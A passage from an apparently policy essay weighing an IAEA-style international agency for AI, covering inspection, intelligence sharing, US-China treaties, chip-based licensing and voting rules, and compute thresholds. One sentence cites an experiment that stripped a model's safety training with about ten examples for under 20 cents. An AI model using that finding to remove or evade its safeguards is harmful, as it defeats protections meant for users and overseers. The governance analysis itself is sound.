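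| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the chips and other equipment in each data centre | Low, because it needs an authority that can demand the list |

The most feasible tools are thus the least like inspection, and they would cover countries unevenly. Journalists and investors can find out more about American companies than about Chinese ones, so a database of public information would probably contain more evidence against the United States. Krawec recommends comparing public sources with companies' reports and independent measurements, as the IAEA does, but those measurements would require access that no government has yet offered.

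Without that access, an AI agency would rely heavily on its members' intelligence services. The United States would probably supply the most intelligence, as it does for the IAEA, and would also have the most computing power to inspect. It would probably have the best information about a hidden Chinese data centre, while China would have the strongest motive to look for an American one. Each could dismiss the other's evidence as hostile, as North Korea did in 1993.

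Trade secrets would add to the difficulty. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. West German nuclear companies had the same worry in the 1960s, and details of how a leading AI model works may be worth far more than those companies' secrets.

### Private companies in two countries

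The IAEA makes agreements with states, and each state is responsible for its laboratories. An AI agency would need the United States to make its companies admit inspectors. The US government mostly asks for their co-operation. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The order to Anthropic the same month shows that the government can act forcefully to restrict foreigners' access, but it would have to use that kind of power to let foreign inspectors in.

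An AI agreement would also need a different bargain from the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the superpowers were restraining other countries and could reward them for agreeing. The most important restraints on AI would apply to the United States and China themselves, and no third country has an equivalent reward to offer them. Access to advanced models might persuade Kenya or Chile to accept inspection, but it would not persuade the United States, which already has them.

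The START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, may be a better guide than the IAEA. Each side inspected the other on equal terms, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. Either side could respond to a violation by suspending its own compliance, without needing a majority on an international board. Wasil and colleagues describe how that system broke down. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

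A similar treaty between the United States and China would treat those two alike but exclude Australia, Brazil and every other country. It would also depend on a relationship that is already poor. Before the November talks, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

### Would the great powers accept equal rules?

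The most direct remedy is to exempt no state. A treaty could require inspection of every training run above a certain size, wherever it took place. The European Union's AI law already uses a size threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Under such a treaty, nearly all inspections would be in the United States and China because of where the computers are, rather than because of a list of favoured states.

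A treaty that required inspections only of large training runs would miss some dangers. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Inspectors would not catch someone doing this to a downloaded model.

The usual objection to an IAEA-like body for AI is that great powers would refuse to join on equal terms. They have accepted equal rules about a technology they were willing to give up, but they are not yet willing to give up AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires all members, including the United States, Russia and China, to destroy their chemical weapons. By the time those three signed it in 1993, their armed forces had little need for these weapons. By contrast, Washington and Beijing both expect AI to make them richer and stronger, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of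 globalist regulation" of it, VOA reported.

Automatic triggers would address a different problem, that the board can overlook an ally's breach. A treaty could require the agency to report to all members, without a vote, any government that kept inspectors out of a data centre for 30 days. The trigger should be a fact that needs little interpretation, such as a refused visit or a missing declaration. If every minor error led to a report, the board would soon look for ways around the rule.

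The Chemical Weapons Convention has an automatic procedure for inspections. A member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council (31 members) vote against it within 12 hours, so a few allies could not block it. Yet no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Someone still has to start an automatic procedure, and a government may hesitate to accuse a powerful country in public.

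Some researchers propose building enforcement into the chips, which would mean that no one needs the Security Council's permission to enforce a limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose hardware that limits how much computing a training run can use, or that stops working without a renewable licence. Gomes suggests that chips should check in regularly and lose some capacity if they don't, and notes that a group of states could set the rules together.

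Politics would still enter through the rule for renewing licences. Suppose that 35 governments decided by a two-thirds majority of all members, or 24 votes:

| If the 35 governments do nothing | What 24 votes can do | What 12 governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| The licence expires | Renew it | Shut down a country's data centres by refusing to renew |
| The licence continues | Cancel it | Protect a country by refusing to cancel |

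A great power with many allies would want licences to continue by default. If the body had the same members as the IAEA's 2026–27 Board, the 16 Western governments could protect the United States on their own. China would need 11 partners to protect itself, but only Russia and Niger voted with it against referring Iran in September 2026.

Building controls into new chips would also unintentionally exempt existing ones, which Gomes accepts would stay in use for years with few or no built-in controls. Most of these are in the United States and China, so the countries that already had the most computing power would keep it largely uncontrolled, while newcomers bought restricted chips. The same paper proposes regional authorities, for example under the African Union or the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, to check that chips follow the rules. This would give smaller countries some control over inspections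 at home but none over inspections in the United States or China. China would also have reason to suspect hidden American controls in the new chips, since most chips are based on Nvidia's designs.

Governments would find published criteria the easiest of the three remedies to accept, because they could adopt them without admitting anyone to a data centre. The criteria could set the size above which a company must declare a training run and define what counts as refusing an inspection. Agreeing on what makes a model dangerous would be harder. Rost cites a finding that the leading companies' safety policies share no common threshold for this.

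In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities before developers show they have adequate safeguards. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI*. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to measure computing power, which is easier to check, but they expect better methods to reduce the amount needed for a given level of ability. Someone would have to keep lowering the limit, and each revision would give companies and governments another chance to lobby. Outsiders could still see when the agency departed from a published rule, which they cannot do with the IAEA's confidential inspection plans.

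Some people doubt that an agency is feasible or desirable. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru (2026) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. The IAEA's Director General, Grossi, opposed global control of AI in a July interview with the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026).

Gomes is more hopeful that self-interest will bring the leading countries in. Companies dislike facing different rules in every market, and chipmakers might accept built-in controls in return for permission to export more. This argument is plausible for companies but less convincing for governments that see AI as a military advantage, and a treaty needs those governments' consent.

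The agreement that the United States and China have reached so far requires very little of them, but the requirements are the same for both. They could build on it by promising to report serious incidents to every country affected, which would have covered the Australian files. Later, they could inspect a few of each other's large data centres.

Smaller countries would have to decide whether to accept inspection before the two leading countries did. Accepting first would recreate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of members and weaken the smaller countries' bargaining power. West Germany and Japan bargained over the same choice in the 1960s, but the offer they won from President Johnson let the United States decide which of its plants inspectors could see.
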